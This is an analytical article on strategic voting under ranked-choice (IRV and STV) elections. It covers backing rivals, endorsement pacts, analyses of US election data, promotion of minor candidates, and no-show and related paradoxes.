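| Candidate | To win | Last two, own first choices only | Last two, any ballots | Share head to head against Trump |
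|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeSantis | 12.87 | 6.63 | 2.87 | 43.75 |
| Ramaswamy | 17.75 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 41.27 |
| Haley | 24.8 | 0 | 0 | 37.74 |
| Christie | 36.35 | not published | 4.62 | 31.87 |

No mix of added ballots could elect a challenger with fewer ballots than adding first-choice votes for that challenger alone. Trump's 47.6 percent kept him in the last two unless someone added at least 42.8 percent more ballots, so each challenger had to make up a head-to-head deficit against him. Helping a third candidate gave Engardio an easier last opponent, but it couldn't do that here. The first-choice votes each challenger needed to beat Trump were also more than enough to carry that challenger through the earlier rounds.

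Haley finished second but needed nearly twice as many added votes to win as DeSantis, who finished fourth. Many of her voters ranked DeSantis and Ramaswamy above Trump, but fewer of their voters ranked her above Trump. When DeSantis was eliminated, for example, 5.8 of his 15.2 points went to Trump and 4.5 to Haley. Reason's *How Ranked Choice Voting Would Sort the Republican Primary Field* cites the same count as a sign that Haley had the best chance of uniting the voters opposed to Trump. Her second place does suggest that, but the head-to-head results favour DeSantis.

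DeSantis's distance from winning also changed less than his place in the count. In late August, FairVote's *New ranked choice poll examines the Republican presidential field after first debate* reported that he reached the final round and lost to Trump, 56 percent to 44. A month later he finished fourth, but his share against Trump was still 44 percent. Over that month, his share of first choices fell from 19 percent to 13, while Ramaswamy's rose from 7 to 13.

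The September pollsters also surveyed a separate sample of 400 voters in early-voting states, in which DeSantis won the ranked count by 51 percent to 49. But Otis and Laverty's appendix shows Trump ahead of DeSantis in the same sample. Either lead is well within the sample's margin of error of 4.9 points.

### To finish second, help Christie

Ramaswamy could reach the last two with 4.25 percent more ballots that ranked him first, or with 1.25 percent more that ranked Christie first, which is ten people in a sample of 801.

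Those ten lift Christie to about 12.05 percent in the ninth round, just above Haley's 11.9, so Haley is eliminated. Christie keeps the 8.4 points that had moved Haley from fourth place to second. Haley's ballots spread more widely among the remaining candidates. DeSantis is eliminated next, and his ballots put Ramaswamy ahead of Christie. Christie is then eliminated, leaving Ramaswamy and Trump as the last two.

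Deshpande and colleagues attribute the saving to the fact that many of Christie's votes rank Haley next, while not many of Haley's rank Christie next. Second choices alone show a smaller difference. According to Otis and Laverty, 40 percent of Christie's voters ranked Haley second and 34 percent of Haley's ranked Christie second. By the ninth round, though, many of the other candidates Christie's voters liked had been eliminated, and 78 percent of his ballots went to Haley.

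DeSantis needs 2 percent more ballots for Christie and 0.87 percent more for himself. Christie needs only 1.25 percent to outlast Haley, so the rest must be there to help him outlast Ramaswamy, who is eliminated after Haley in this plan. The 0.87 percent keeps DeSantis ahead of Ramaswamy in the same round. DeSantis would still need those votes if the added Christie ballots ranked him second, because those ballots count for Christie until he is eliminated. Once Ramaswamy is out, DeSantis outlasts Christie.

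Christie's plan uses the same two kinds of ballot, 3.75 percent for himself and 0.87 percent for DeSantis. He helps DeSantis because, if DeSantis were eliminated before Ramaswamy, the transferred votes would put Ramaswamy too far ahead for Christie to catch.

The two plans differ only in how many ballots rank Christie first. With 0.87 percent for DeSantis, DeSantis takes second place if Christie gets at least 2 percent but less than 3.75 percent. At 3.75 percent or more, Christie takes it. DeSantis's campaign would have to land within a 1.75-point range using a poll with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points.

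Deshpande and colleagues report in their abstract that the best plan for several candidates was to support a rival. This was the best plan for finishing second, but not for winning. *Simpler Than You Think* calls backing rivals "a dominant strategy" in this study. In game theory, a dominant strategy does at least as well as any other no matter what everyone else does, but helping Christie works only if the ballots are close to those in the poll.

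### Drawing the sample again

A different 801 people would have given somewhat different rankings. To see how much this matters, Deshpande and colleagues used bootstrapping. They drew 801 responses at random from the poll, putting each one back before the next draw, so some respondents appeared several times and others not at all. They did this 1,000 times and treated each sample as a separate election.

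With no ballots added, Haley reached the last two in 68.8 percent of the resamples. The researchers then applied each candidate's plan, calculated from the original poll, to all 1,000 resamples. They also tried a version in which the ballots for a rival ranked the strategist second. The table shows how often each candidate joined Trump in the last two.

| Added ballots | Haley | Ramaswamy | DeSantis | Christie |
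|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68.8% | 24.4% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Ramaswamy's plan | 46.7% | 38.6% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| The same, with Ramaswamy second | 43.4% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| DeSantis's plan | 33.1% | 38.1% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| The same, with DeSantis second | 31.7% | 31.6% | 27.6% | 9.1% |
| Christie's plan | 11.5% | 37.9% | 23.8% | 26.8% |
| The same, with Christie second | 10.9% | 33.4% | 23.8% | 31.9% |

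Each plan raised its own candidate's chances, but the original plans all succeeded less than 40 percent of the time. DeSantis's plan helped Ramaswamy almost as much as it helped DeSantis, and left Ramaswamy about twice as likely to reach the last two. Ramaswamy did nearly as well under that plan (38.1 percent) as under his own (38.6 percent). All three plans reliably weakened Haley, but someone other than the plan's own candidate often took her place.

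Naming the strategist second raised Ramaswamy's chance by 4.5 points, Christie's by 5.1 and DeSantis's by 7.9. It did not change the chances of the rival ranked first, since the second choice counts only after that rival is eliminated. In the original poll, every plan worked without the second name. In the resamples, it helped whenever the rival was eliminated too early and the ballots could transfer to the strategist.

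Deshpande and colleagues don't report how often Ramaswamy would have succeeded with the same 1.25 percent of ballots ranking him first, so the resamples show that helping Christie was risky but not that adding selfish ballots would have worked more often. In the original poll, 1.25 percent of selfish ballots would have left Ramaswamy 3 points short. They might have been enough in resamples where he was close to Haley.

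The researchers also recalculated the smallest addition for each resample, as if the campaign knew exactly which ballots it faced. This table shows how often a candidate could then reach the last two, under three limits on the number of added ballots.

| Candidate | No additions | Up to 3% | Up to 4% | Up to 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Haley | 68.8% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Ramaswamy | 24.4% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 91.6% |
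| DeSantis | 5.3% | 41.3% | 60.3% | 73.7% |
| Christie | 1.5% | 20.1% | 31.9% | 48.4% |

The figures leave out the few resamples in which too many candidates remained to search (2 percent of all resamples at the highest limit). Where the ordinary test for irrelevant candidates failed, the researchers also checked whether the budget could save a weak candidate from elimination for more than one round. That check can miss small plans, so some of these percentages may be slightly low.

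The two tables together show how much a campaign would gain from knowing the ballots. With a limit of 3 percent, Ramaswamy's tailored plans added an average of 1.44 percent to the ballots and could put him in the last two in 73.2 percent of resamples. His fixed plan added 1.25 percent and succeeded in 38.6 percent of resamples. DeSantis's tailored plans succeeded about twice as often as his fixed plan while adding fewer ballots, an average of 1.71 percent compared with 2.87 percent.

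The tailored plans varied widely. In resamples where Ramaswamy missed the last two but could have reached them with an addition of up to 5 percent, the smallest addition went only to Christie in 39 percent of cases and only to Ramaswamy in 28 percent. Most of the others split votes between the two or included some for DeSantis. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that plans based on helping rivals are fragile. In 90 percent of the cases where Haley needed help, by contrast, her best plan was to add votes for herself.

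The figures also show a more stable pattern. The categories that include Christie total about 70 percent for Ramaswamy and 73 percent for DeSantis. A campaign that guessed Christie was worth helping would usually have been right, but it would have had much more trouble working out how many votes to give him and whether other candidates also needed votes.

### Real polls are less accurate than resamples

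The 1.1-point gap between Haley and Christie was smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.7 points for shares of this size in a simple random sample of 801. Chance could easily have reversed the gap, which is why small additions had such large effects on the resamples.

Bootstrapping covers only this kind of error. It assumes the original respondents represent the voters, so if Haley's supporters were less willing to answer the poll, every resample also has too few of them. It also doesn't account for voters changing their minds before the election.

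Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues estimated the full error in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* by comparing 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level American elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most reported margins of error implied. Polls for the same election also shared an average bias of about 2 points, because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar methods to guess who will vote. A campaign therefore can't remove all of the error by averaging several polls.

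Deshpande and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to expect more uncertainty than their resamples show. It is hard to say how much more, because Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied contests between two main candidates, close to election day, and found larger errors earlier in the campaign. The Republican poll had 13 candidates and took place more than three months before the first contest. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) adds that the factor of two doesn't apply to every kind of survey. Large samples that aren't random can be wrong by many times their stated margin, while careful random samples can do better. FairVote's August poll recruited half its respondents by text message and half from an online panel.

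### Which additions are safe

A candidate can always safely add first-choice votes for themselves. Deshpande and colleagues state in the second half of Proposition 5.6 that no other addition has this guarantee. Any plan that ranks someone else first can improve a candidate's chances beforehand and still end up harming them.

Helping a rival backfires when the strategist is then eliminated just behind that rival. Suppose that, of 106 ballots, 40 rank *y* first, 34 rank the strategist *s* first and 32 rank *x* first. Without added ballots, *x* is eliminated, 25 of *x*'s ballots pass to *s* and seven to *y*, and *s* wins by 59 to 47. But the campaign for *s* has a poll that shows *x*'s supporters leaning towards *y*, so it gets three more people to vote for *x*. Now *x* has 35 votes and *s*, with 34, is eliminated first, so the campaign has cost its own candidate the win. Ranking *s* second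 on the three added ballots would not help, because *s* is eliminated before those second choices could count.

The proposition assumes nothing about the existing ballots, but campaigns usually know something about them. Ballots that rank a hopeless candidate, such as Kenneth Piper in District 7, first and the strategist second would be nearly as safe as selfish ones but would have no advantage over them. The rivals worth helping are those close to survival, and a polling error of a point or two can decide whether they stay in.

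### Why partners endorse each other

Candidates under IRV often ask their supporters to rank an ally second. This changes existing ballots instead of adding new ones. Deshpande and colleagues analyse it by assuming that a candidate can change only the part of a ballot below the candidate's own name. Christie, for example, could persuade his supporters to rank Haley next but couldn't persuade Haley's supporters to move him above her.

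By Proposition 5.3, such a pact can't benefit all its members if everyone knows the ballots in advance. When the first partner leaves the count, the other partners are still in, so their supporters' ballots still count for them, even if those ballots rank the departing partner next. The departing partner's own supporters have changed only the names below that partner's. Every candidate's total up to that round is therefore the same as it would have been without the pact, and the departing partner would have left in the same round anyway.

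District 7 shows how one-sided the gains from mutual endorsements can be. If Engardio and Nguyen had endorsed each other, and 1,096 of the 6,909 Nguyen voters whose ballots passed to Melgar had ranked Engardio next instead, Engardio would have won by 17,466 votes to 17,465. Nguyen would still have been eliminated in the same round with 10,855 votes.

Partners can all have reason to join a pact when they don't know which of them will be eliminated first. Suppose *a* and *b* face a stronger opponent, *z*, who has 40 of 100 votes. One partner will have 31 votes and the other 29, with each equally likely to be ahead. Without a pact, the trailing partner's ballots split 14 to the other partner and 15 to *z*, who wins by 55 to 45. If the partners endorse each other and all their supporters follow, the leading partner gets all 29 and wins by 60 to 40. The pact raises each partner's chance of winning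 from zero to one half, although whoever trails still gains nothing. This example illustrates Proposition 5.5, that under some kinds of uncertainty every partner can expect beforehand to benefit.

"Benefit" again means extra votes in some round, not a better result. Under any fixed elimination order, a pact can't reduce a partner's votes, according to the proof of Proposition 5.5. But a pact may change the order.

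For instance, suppose *a* has 39 votes, *z* 29, *y* 22 and *b* 10, and all of *b*'s supporters rank *y* next. When *b* goes out, *y* rises to 32. Then *z* goes out, 20 of *z*'s ballots pass to *a* and 9 to *y*, and *a* wins by 59 to 41. Now suppose *b* persuades its supporters to rank *a* next instead. When *b* goes out, *a* rises to 49 and *y* stays at 22, so *y* goes out next instead of *z*. If *y*'s supporters all rank *z* next, *z* beats *a* by 51 to 49, so *b*'s endorsement makes *a* lose.

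Moving those ten votes to *a* causes trouble because it takes them away from *y*. If *b*'s ballots would otherwise have exhausted, moving them to *a* would be like adding first-choice votes for *a*, which could not hurt *a*. A pact between two candidates is therefore safest for the survivor when it persuades supporters who would have ranked nobody else.

Pacts are even less stable if the partners can add ballots. Only one partner can win a single seat, and when there are several seats, a partner who expects to win may still prefer the other to be eliminated early, because all of the other's ballots can then transfer. Deshpande and colleagues point out that the stronger partner might even add votes to cause this elimination.

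### A pact in New York

Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander endorsed each other before New York City's Democratic mayoral primary in June 2025, in which their main opponent was the former governor Andrew Cuomo. FairVote's *New York City cast vote record*, which uses the individual ballots, shows that 65 percent of Mamdani's voters ranked Lander second, while 40 percent of Lander's ranked Mamdani second. Lander's endorsement was the one that mattered in the count, and fewer voters followed it. Full compliance, as in the example with 60 votes to 40, is therefore a generous assumption.

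Lander finished third. Of his ballots that didn't exhaust, 73 percent went to Mamdani, who beat Cuomo by 56 percent to 44. The second choices of Mamdani's voters never counted, so Lander got no votes from them, as Proposition 5.3 implies. If Mamdani had been eliminated before Lander, those second choices would have helped Lander a lot. Lander would have beaten Cuomo head to head, despite having far fewer first choices.

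Hutchinson and Mohamud (2025), in *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries*, call the effect of the endorsements difficult to measure. Another campaign was also urging voters to rank both men and leave Cuomo off, and many would probably have ranked both without the endorsements. Mamdani led Cuomo 44 percent to 37 percent on first choices, so he might have won without the pact.

The proposition's assumption that a joint campaign won't change any voter's first choice may not hold either. If an endorsement of Mamdani led some of Lander's supporters to rank Mamdani first, Lander would have had fewer votes from the start.

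Candidates may also care who wins if they lose. ABC7 New York's *Mamdani, Lander cross-endorse each other in bid to defeat Cuomo* quotes a political strategist, Trip Yang, who observed that many Lander supporters in polls were ranking Cuomo second. On the final ballots, 61 percent of Lander's voters preferred Mamdani to Cuomo and 20 percent preferred Cuomo. Deshpande and colleagues count a candidate as benefiting only from extra votes for that candidate. If Lander wanted to keep Cuomo out of office, he could have had good reason to join the pact even if he had known he would finish third.

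## How often supporting a rival pays in real elections

Engardio could have won San Francisco's District 7 with 798 added votes for Nguyen instead of 2,192 for Engardio. Helping a rival rarely reduces the number of added votes a candidate needs. *Simpler Than You Think* searched 110 American elections for losing candidates who could have won with fewer added ballots by helping a rival. It found none among candidates who could have won with up to 20 percent more ballots, but it found some among those further from winning.

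### What the study measured

The study covers 54 Democratic primaries in New York City in June 2021, 52 contests in Alaska and four in Portland, Oregon. The New York contests had two to 15 candidates. In Alaska, all candidates for an office run in a single primary, and the top four go on to an IRV election in November. Portland's four council districts used STV for the first time in November 2024, each electing three members from a field of 16 to 30.

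The researchers used the officials' records of individual ballots to calculate the fewest added ballots each losing candidate needed to win. They also checked whether that smallest addition had to include any ballots that named a rival.

The researchers capped the number of added ballots in each search. The cap was 40 percent of the ballots cast for New York contests with up to ten candidates, and 100 percent for Alaska. For contests with more candidates, they used the highest cap their program could handle, which was 8.5 to 35 percent in New York and 4.7 to 12.4 percent in Portland.

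The study used the same gaps to test whether exhausted ballots affected results, since filling in a ballot's missing choices works much like adding a new ballot at that point in the count. It concluded that completing these ballots would probably have changed three of the 110 results. One was the New York mayoral primary, where more than 140,000 ballots were exhausted by the last round, nearly 20 times Adams's lead over Garcia. Garcia probably wins if each exhausted ballot is completed to resemble the full ballots with the same first choice, but Adams almost certainly stays ahead if ballots are completed without regard to first choice.

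Average margins of victory were also 9.2 percentage points smaller in New York and 11.4 points smaller in Alaska than in earlier plurality elections. The researchers don't claim that the new voting method caused the drop.

### How much the 20 percent result proves

The finding that nobody within 20 percent of winning needed to help a rival covers all 106 single-winner contests, but many of them could not have produced a counterexample, because helping a rival can save votes only if there are at least three candidates. State of Alaska's *Election Summary Report* (2024) shows that ten of the study's Alaska contests had only one name on the ballot. The study treats the combined write-in votes in those contests as a second candidate, who would have needed 88 to 95 percent more ballots to win. Another 26 contests had two names, so 36 of the 52 Alaska contests had no third candidate to help.

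One of the other 16 does not seem to be from 2024. The study lists it as "House of Rep.", with 189,389 votes and two losing candidates who each needed 2.7 percent more. These figures fit the August 2022 special election between Peltola, Palin and Begich. The first-round totals for that election in RCVis' *Alaska House of Representatives Special Election* add up to 188,666.

Four of the New York contests also had only two candidates. In many others, even the closest loser needed over 20 percent more ballots to win. That leaves 39 contests, 26 in New York and 13 in Alaska, with at least three named candidates and a known way for a loser to win with less than 20 percent more ballots. In all 39, the smallest such additions were selfish.

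If these 39 were a random sample of such contests, finding no exceptions would still be compatible with a true exception rate of about 7 percent. The contests come from just two places, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The caps weaken the evidence further. Six of the seven New York contests with more than ten candidates had caps below 20 percent, ranging from 8.5 to 18 percent. Large fields offer the most rivals to help, but the program's shortcuts may have discarded some plans in those contests that needed few votes. The result is most reliable for contests with three to ten candidates.

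### Why the saving is rare

A runner-up can benefit in the way Engardio could have only if the original winner is eliminated before the last round, which usually takes many added votes. With three candidates left in the New York mayoral primary, Adams had 354,657 votes, Garcia had 266,932 and Wiley had 254,728. Garcia and Wiley would have needed 187,656 added votes in total to both overtake Adams and meet in the last round. Garcia needed only 7,198 added first-choice votes to beat Adams directly.

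In District 7, the winner, Melgar, was much easier to remove because she trailed Engardio until the last round and was only just ahead of Nguyen. A plan like Engardio's normally requires a winner who comes from behind. Lockwood, writing for Rank the Vote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, counts only three of the 63 contests in New York's 2021 primaries in which the winner did not lead on first choices.

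The argument used earlier for Trump also gives a general lower limit. If the winner has a share *w* of the first choices, eliminating this candidate before the last round takes an addition of more than

3*w* − 1,

as a share of the ballots cast. A winner with 40 percent of first choices can't be removed before the last round with fewer than 20 percent more ballots.

In New York's first council district, Christopher Marte had 39.4 percent of first choices, so eliminating Marte before the last round would have taken at least 18.2 percent more ballots. Adding first-choice votes for Jenny Low would have beaten Marte with only 17.07 percent more. In 12 of the 15 Alaska contests from 2024 with at least three named candidates, the leader had more than 46 percent of first choices. Eliminating the leader before the last round in any of those 12 would have meant increasing the number of ballots by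 nearly 39 percent or more. In District 7, Melgar had 20 percent of first choices, so the formula set no minimum.

The audit research described earlier also supports this. In 26 of the 28 American contests it studied, any plan to change the winner would have required at least as many added votes as the last-round lead.

District 7 still shows that the 20 percent result does not hold in every election. Deshpande and colleagues found a plan there that added ballots equal to 2.2 percent of the 36,626 remaining, compared with 6.0 percent for selfish additions. But they chose the district as an illustration, so it is not evidence that such cases are common.

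### The New York contests where a rival helped

With larger additions allowed, 11 of the 54 New York contests had at least one candidate whose smallest addition included ballots for a rival. These contests had 15 such candidates, none of them a runner-up. For seven of the 15, the smallest addition included ballots for the runner-up alone, as the next table shows. All figures in the table are percentages of the ballots cast.

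| Contest | Candidate's finish | Smallest addition | Part for the runner-up | Runner-up's own victory gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Council District 23 | 4th | 20.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Council District 23 | 3rd | 22.9 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Council District 48 | 4th | 25.9 | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| Manhattan borough president | 3rd | 26.2 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Council District 18 | 4th | 27.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Council District 32 | 3rd | 33.2 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
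| Council District 35 | 3rd | 35.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 |

The other eight candidates each needed some ballots that ranked a rival first and the candidate second. These ballots never exceeded 1.6 percent of the ballots cast. In all 15 plans, at least four-fifths of the added ballots were first-choice votes for the candidate.

District 23 shows how the two kinds of ballot work together. The study labels the candidates by finishing order, so *A* won, *B* came second and *D* came fourth. If *D* adds only first-choice votes, *D* has to beat *A* in the last round, which takes 27.0 percent more ballots, or about 4,460.

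The smaller plan adds about 360 ballots for *B* and 2,990 for *D*. With three candidates left, *A* is now eliminated before *B*, and enough of *A*'s ballots pass to *D* for *D* to beat *B*. The additions total 20.3 percent, about 1,100 fewer votes than the larger plan.

In District 18, the saving is too small to matter. Candidate *D* needed 27.9 percent with selfish additions alone and 27.4 percent with help for *B*, a difference of about 70 votes. To save those 70 votes, the campaign would have had to turn out about 340 people for *B*, who was only about 550 votes from winning. If fewer of *D*'s own supporters then turned out than planned, *D* would still lose and *B* would be much closer to winning.

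All of these plans are also very large for a real campaign. Even the smallest would have required one new voter for every five who took part. They show that supporting a rival can reduce the number of added votes needed in an ordinary city primary, but no candidate in the table was close enough to winning for the reduction to make much practical difference.

### When third place was closer than second

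Among candidates within 20 percent of winning, the finishing order differed from the order of the victory gaps in only two of the single-winner contests, both in New York.

In Council District 36, the third-placed candidate needed 7.4 percent more ballots to win, while the runner-up needed 11.8 percent, a difference of about 1,000 votes out of 23,244. The third-placed candidate would have been a stronger opponent for the winner in the final round, but was eliminated just before it. In Council District 40, the third-placed candidate needed 13.4 percent more ballots, and the runner-up could not have won within the 14 percent cap.

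In both cases the third-placed candidate, like Nguyen in San Francisco, needed only more first-choice votes, not votes for a rival. A misleading finishing order is therefore a separate problem from needing to support a rival, although both arise when a different opponent in the final round would have changed the result.

With larger additions allowed, the study reports 13 mismatches in New York and one in Alaska, in the presidential contest. Its table marks 15 for New York, including Council District 29, even though the gaps listed there follow the finishing order. The mismatches mostly involve candidates who were far from winning. In Alaska's presidential contest, for example, the candidates who swapped places needed between 46 and 51 percent more ballots.

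The "House of Rep." contest counts as a match, with gaps of 2.7 percent for both losers. But on the ballot table used earlier for the 2022 special election, Begich needed 69 fewer votes than Palin, a difference that disappears when the percentages are rounded. Without rounding, the contest would be another case in which third place was closer to winning than second place.

### Portland's three-seat districts

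In Portland, all the plans the study found on the actual ballots were selfish. District 1 had the most candidates close to winning a seat. Terrence Hayes needed 1.60 percent more ballots to take the third seat from Jamie Dumphy, Steph Routh needed 1.93 percent, Noah Ernst 2.81 percent and Timur Ender 4.21 percent. Routh was eliminated before Ernst but was closer to winning. The fourth-placed candidate needed about 1.1 percent in District 4 and 5.7 percent in District 2. In District 3, nobody could have displaced a winner within the cap of 12.36 percent.

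The researchers then resampled the ballots, as Deshpande and colleagues had done with the Republican poll. They describe 100 samples for each district, although the percentages published for District 1 are consistent with 84. Before ballots were added, the original winners won in every sample, but some of the smallest additions were of a different kind from those found with the original ballots.

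In every District 1 sample where Hayes or Routh could displace Dumphy within a 4 percent cap, that candidate's smallest plan was selfish. Ernst's smallest plan included some ballots ranking Hayes first in 12 percent of the samples where Ernst could win within the cap. Ender could win in only about a fifth of the samples, and in 61 percent of those the smallest plan included ballots for Hayes. Even then, nearly 96 percent of the added ballots went to Ender alone.

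The usual plan in District 2 meets the study's definition of "non-selfish", unlike the selfish pattern elsewhere, but it gives rivals almost no support. In 85 of the 100 samples, the fourth-placed candidate could take a seat with an average of 5.64 percent more ballots, of which 0.02 percent ranked one of the winners first. That is about one ballot in an addition of more than 4,300.

Helping a rival made a larger difference when the aim was to remove Loretta Smith, one of the stronger winners, instead of Dumphy. Removing her was possible in about 17 percent of the District 1 samples. In most of those, the smallest addition gave Hayes half of the added ballots and Dumphy 18 percent, while the remaining third ranked Routh first and Hayes second. Removing Smith required adding an average of 3.78 percent more ballots, whereas Hayes could take Dumphy's seat with an average of 1.70 percent, all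 of them first-choice votes for Hayes.

### Campaigns that promoted a rival

Political groups spend money on rivals, though usually outside IRV and for a different purpose. The closest practice to Engardio's plan is helping a weak candidate win the other party's primary. Herz gives a 2026 example from Wisconsin in *As Alaska’s US Senate campaign heats up, super PACs boost out-of-state candidates*. A Republican group spent millions promoting Francesca Hong, a Democratic candidate for governor, because it thought she would be easier to beat in November. As in District 7, the aim was to choose the final opponent, but votes for Hong in the primary did not carry over to the general election because the two were separate elections.

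Alaskan campaigns have more often used minor candidates to draw votes from a major opponent. In 2014, Senator Mark Begich's campaign promoted a Libertarian to take votes from the Republican, Dan Sullivan. Alaska Public Media (2020) reported on a similar effort in the 2020 Senate race, a mailing that promoted John Wayne Howe of the Alaskan Independence Party to draw votes from Sullivan. Both elections used plurality voting, so any vote that moved from Sullivan to a minor candidate reduced his final total.

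The tactic continued in a different form after Alaska adopted IRV. In October 2024, the House Democrats' campaign committee posted a page, DCCC's *Nick Begich* (2024), asking for online ads aimed at Republican-leaning white men under 60 without college degrees. The ads were to present Howe, now running for the US House, as a defender of gun rights and oil production. Anchorage Daily News' *A week to go* (2024) reported that a group supporting Mary Peltola was running ads for Howe, who had received 621 votes in the primary. Peltola's own campaign also ran some, according to Alaska Public Media (2024).

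The committee also said that Howe's supporters should "rank him first" and "not consider other choices". Peltola's allies expected Howe to be eliminated early and wanted his ballots to exhaust instead of passing to Nick Begich, the main Republican. This tactic is nearly the opposite of Engardio's, which needed Nguyen to stay in the count until the last round.

Advertising of this kind is also a way of changing ballots rather than adding them. A Begich supporter who switches to Howe and ranks nobody else takes one vote from Begich in the last round, which helps Peltola as much as one new vote for her would, whereas a new voter who ranks only Howe doesn't help her. The study's finding that selfish additions are nearly always best therefore doesn't show whether these ads were worth buying.

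Republicans considered the same approach. Their House campaign committee said that young, liberal Democrats needed to hear about Eric Hafner, a Democrat on the ballot who was in federal prison. But Alaska Public Media found no Republican ads promoting him in Meta's ad library or in the files of the state's largest television station.

The ads for Howe did not change the result. Begich led Peltola by 159,550 first choices to 152,828, with 13,010 for Howe and 3,417 for Hafner. The Alaska Lieutenant Governor's office reported that Begich won 51.31 percent in the last round, a lead of about 8,000 votes. According to Herz, more than 7,000 voters ranked only Howe and Hafner. It is unknown how many of them had seen an ad, or would have voted for Begich without the ads.

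### The same tactic in 2026

Spending on minor candidates grew in Alaska's 2026 Senate race between Peltola and Sullivan. KTOO's *Super PACs try to game Alaska’s open primary for U.S. Senate* (2026) reported that new political groups had spent more than $2 million promoting unknown candidates before the August primary. One group, Fair Deal Alaska, spent about $800,000 on two candidates who might draw votes from Peltola. Another, Right for Alaska, promoted Gerald Heikes as more conservative than Sullivan, although its only listed donor at the time had given mostly to Democrats who support abortion rights.

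These groups wanted to get their candidates into the top four in the primary, which does not use IRV. Any benefit in November would depend on voters who ranked a minor candidate but neither of the main ones.

Heikes reached the general election, but the tactic did not change the winner. Hanson (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* that Peltola won 50.1 percent of first choices to Sullivan's 45.8, so officials did not need to transfer any ballots. Huang (2026) used the ballot records to continue the count unofficially in *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*. In that count, 41 percent of Heikes's ballots would have gone to Sullivan and 18 percent to Peltola, and Peltola would have won by 52.1 percent to 47.9.

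The US House race is harder to judge. Nick Begich faced Bill Hill, an independent supported by the state Democratic Party, and Hafner was on the ballot again. *Who is Eric Hafner?* (Mollman and Miller, 2026) reports that Alaska's Republican Party had gone to court to help keep Hafner on the ballot. Shortly before the election, anonymous text messages urged Democrats to vote for him. *Anonymous texts push Eric Hafner, but no group has reported spending* (Alaska News, 2026) found no group that had reported paying for the messages, so nobody has shown that Begich's supporters were responsible. *Alaska’s U.S. House election includes a last-days push against a candidate* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Hill's campaign tried to warn voters about Hafner.

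Hafner had 7.3 percent on election night (Hanson 2026, *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska’s bigger spoiler*). In the final count, Begich had 47.5 percent of first choices and Hill had 41.7 percent. Begich won the last round by 51.35 percent to 48.65. Huang reports that 45 percent of Hafner's ballots went to Hill and 6 percent to Begich, leaving 49 percent that counted for neither.

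Huang's percentages imply that Hafner received roughly 8 percent of first choices. The Hafner ballots that counted for neither finalist were therefore nearly 4 percent of all ballots, while Begich led the last round by about 2.6 percent. If these voters had ranked a finalist and favoured Hill as strongly as Hafner's other voters did, Hill would have gained about 3 percent on Begich, roughly enough to change the result.

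That assumption may be wrong. People who rank only one candidate may dislike both finalists, and even without a text message, some of Hafner's voters would have chosen the only Democrat on the ballot. Still, the race shows that a minor candidate can matter under IRV when many of that candidate's voters rank nobody else. Removing Begich before the last round, as Engardio's plan would have removed Melgar, would have taken at least 42.5 percent more ballots.

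## When extra votes backfire: no-show and related paradoxes

Suppose the 798 extra voters who could have elected Engardio in District 7 rank Nguyen first, Melgar second and Engardio last. Melgar wins if they stay home, but Engardio wins if they vote. Voting theorists call this a no-show paradox because the voters would get a better result by staying home.

### Three properties that IRV lacks

A voting rule satisfies participation if turning out never gives a voter a worse result than staying at home. According to *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016), Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams first studied this property and showed that STV violates it.

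Monotonicity concerns changes to ballots that voters have already cast. A winning candidate must still win if some voters move that candidate up their ballots and keep the other candidates in the same order.

A voting rule satisfies reinforcement if a candidate who wins in each of two separate groups of voters always wins when the groups are combined.

IRV fails all three, and an electorate of 30 voters is enough to show it.

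| Ballots | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 11 | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 5 | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| 4 | *b*, *c*, *a* |
| 10 | *c*, *b*, *a* |

Candidate *b* has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, and *a* then beats *c*. The next table shows this count and four others with the same voters.

| Who votes, and how | *a* | *b* | *c* | Last round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All 30, as above | 11 | 9 | 10 | *a* 16, *c* 14 |
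| Two of *c*'s voters stay at home | 11 | 9 | 8 | *b* 17, *a* 11 |
| Two of *c*'s voters move *a* from last to first | 13 | 9 | 8 | *b* 17, *a* 13 |
| First group only (17 voters) | 8 | 5 | 4 | *b* 9, *a* 8 |
| Second group only (13 voters) | 3 | 4 | 6 | *b* 7, *c* 6 |

The second row shows the participation failure. If two people who rank *a* last stay at home, their second choice, *b*, wins instead of *a*.

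In the third row, the same two voters rank *a* first instead of *c*, and *a* loses as a result. Unlike adding two new votes for *a*, this switch takes two first-place votes from *c*, so *c* is eliminated before *b*.

The last two rows split the 30 voters into two groups. Candidate *b* wins both groups but loses the combined count. This can happen only if the groups eliminate candidates in different orders. If *c* had the fewest first-place votes in both groups, for example, *c* would also have the fewest in the combined count, and *b* would then beat *a* overall, having beaten *a* in each group. Here the first group eliminates *c* first, the second eliminates *a* first, and the combined electorate eliminates *b* first.

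The reinforcement failure shows that a turnout drive in a friendly area can backfire. If the first group has already voted and *b*'s campaign brings the whole second group to the polls, *b* loses, even though the second group would elect *b* on its own.

### District 7 from the voters' side

Whether the 798 extra voters in District 7 suffer a no-show paradox depends on rankings that the count never uses. If they rank Nguyen first, Engardio second and Melgar third, turning out changes the winner from their last choice to their second. If they rank only Nguyen, their ballots don't show which of the other two they prefer.

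Every no-show paradox is an altruistic addition for the candidate who gains, because the added voters all prefer the old winner to the new one and so can't have ranked the new winner first. But an altruistic addition isn't a no-show paradox if the added voters prefer the new winner to the old one.

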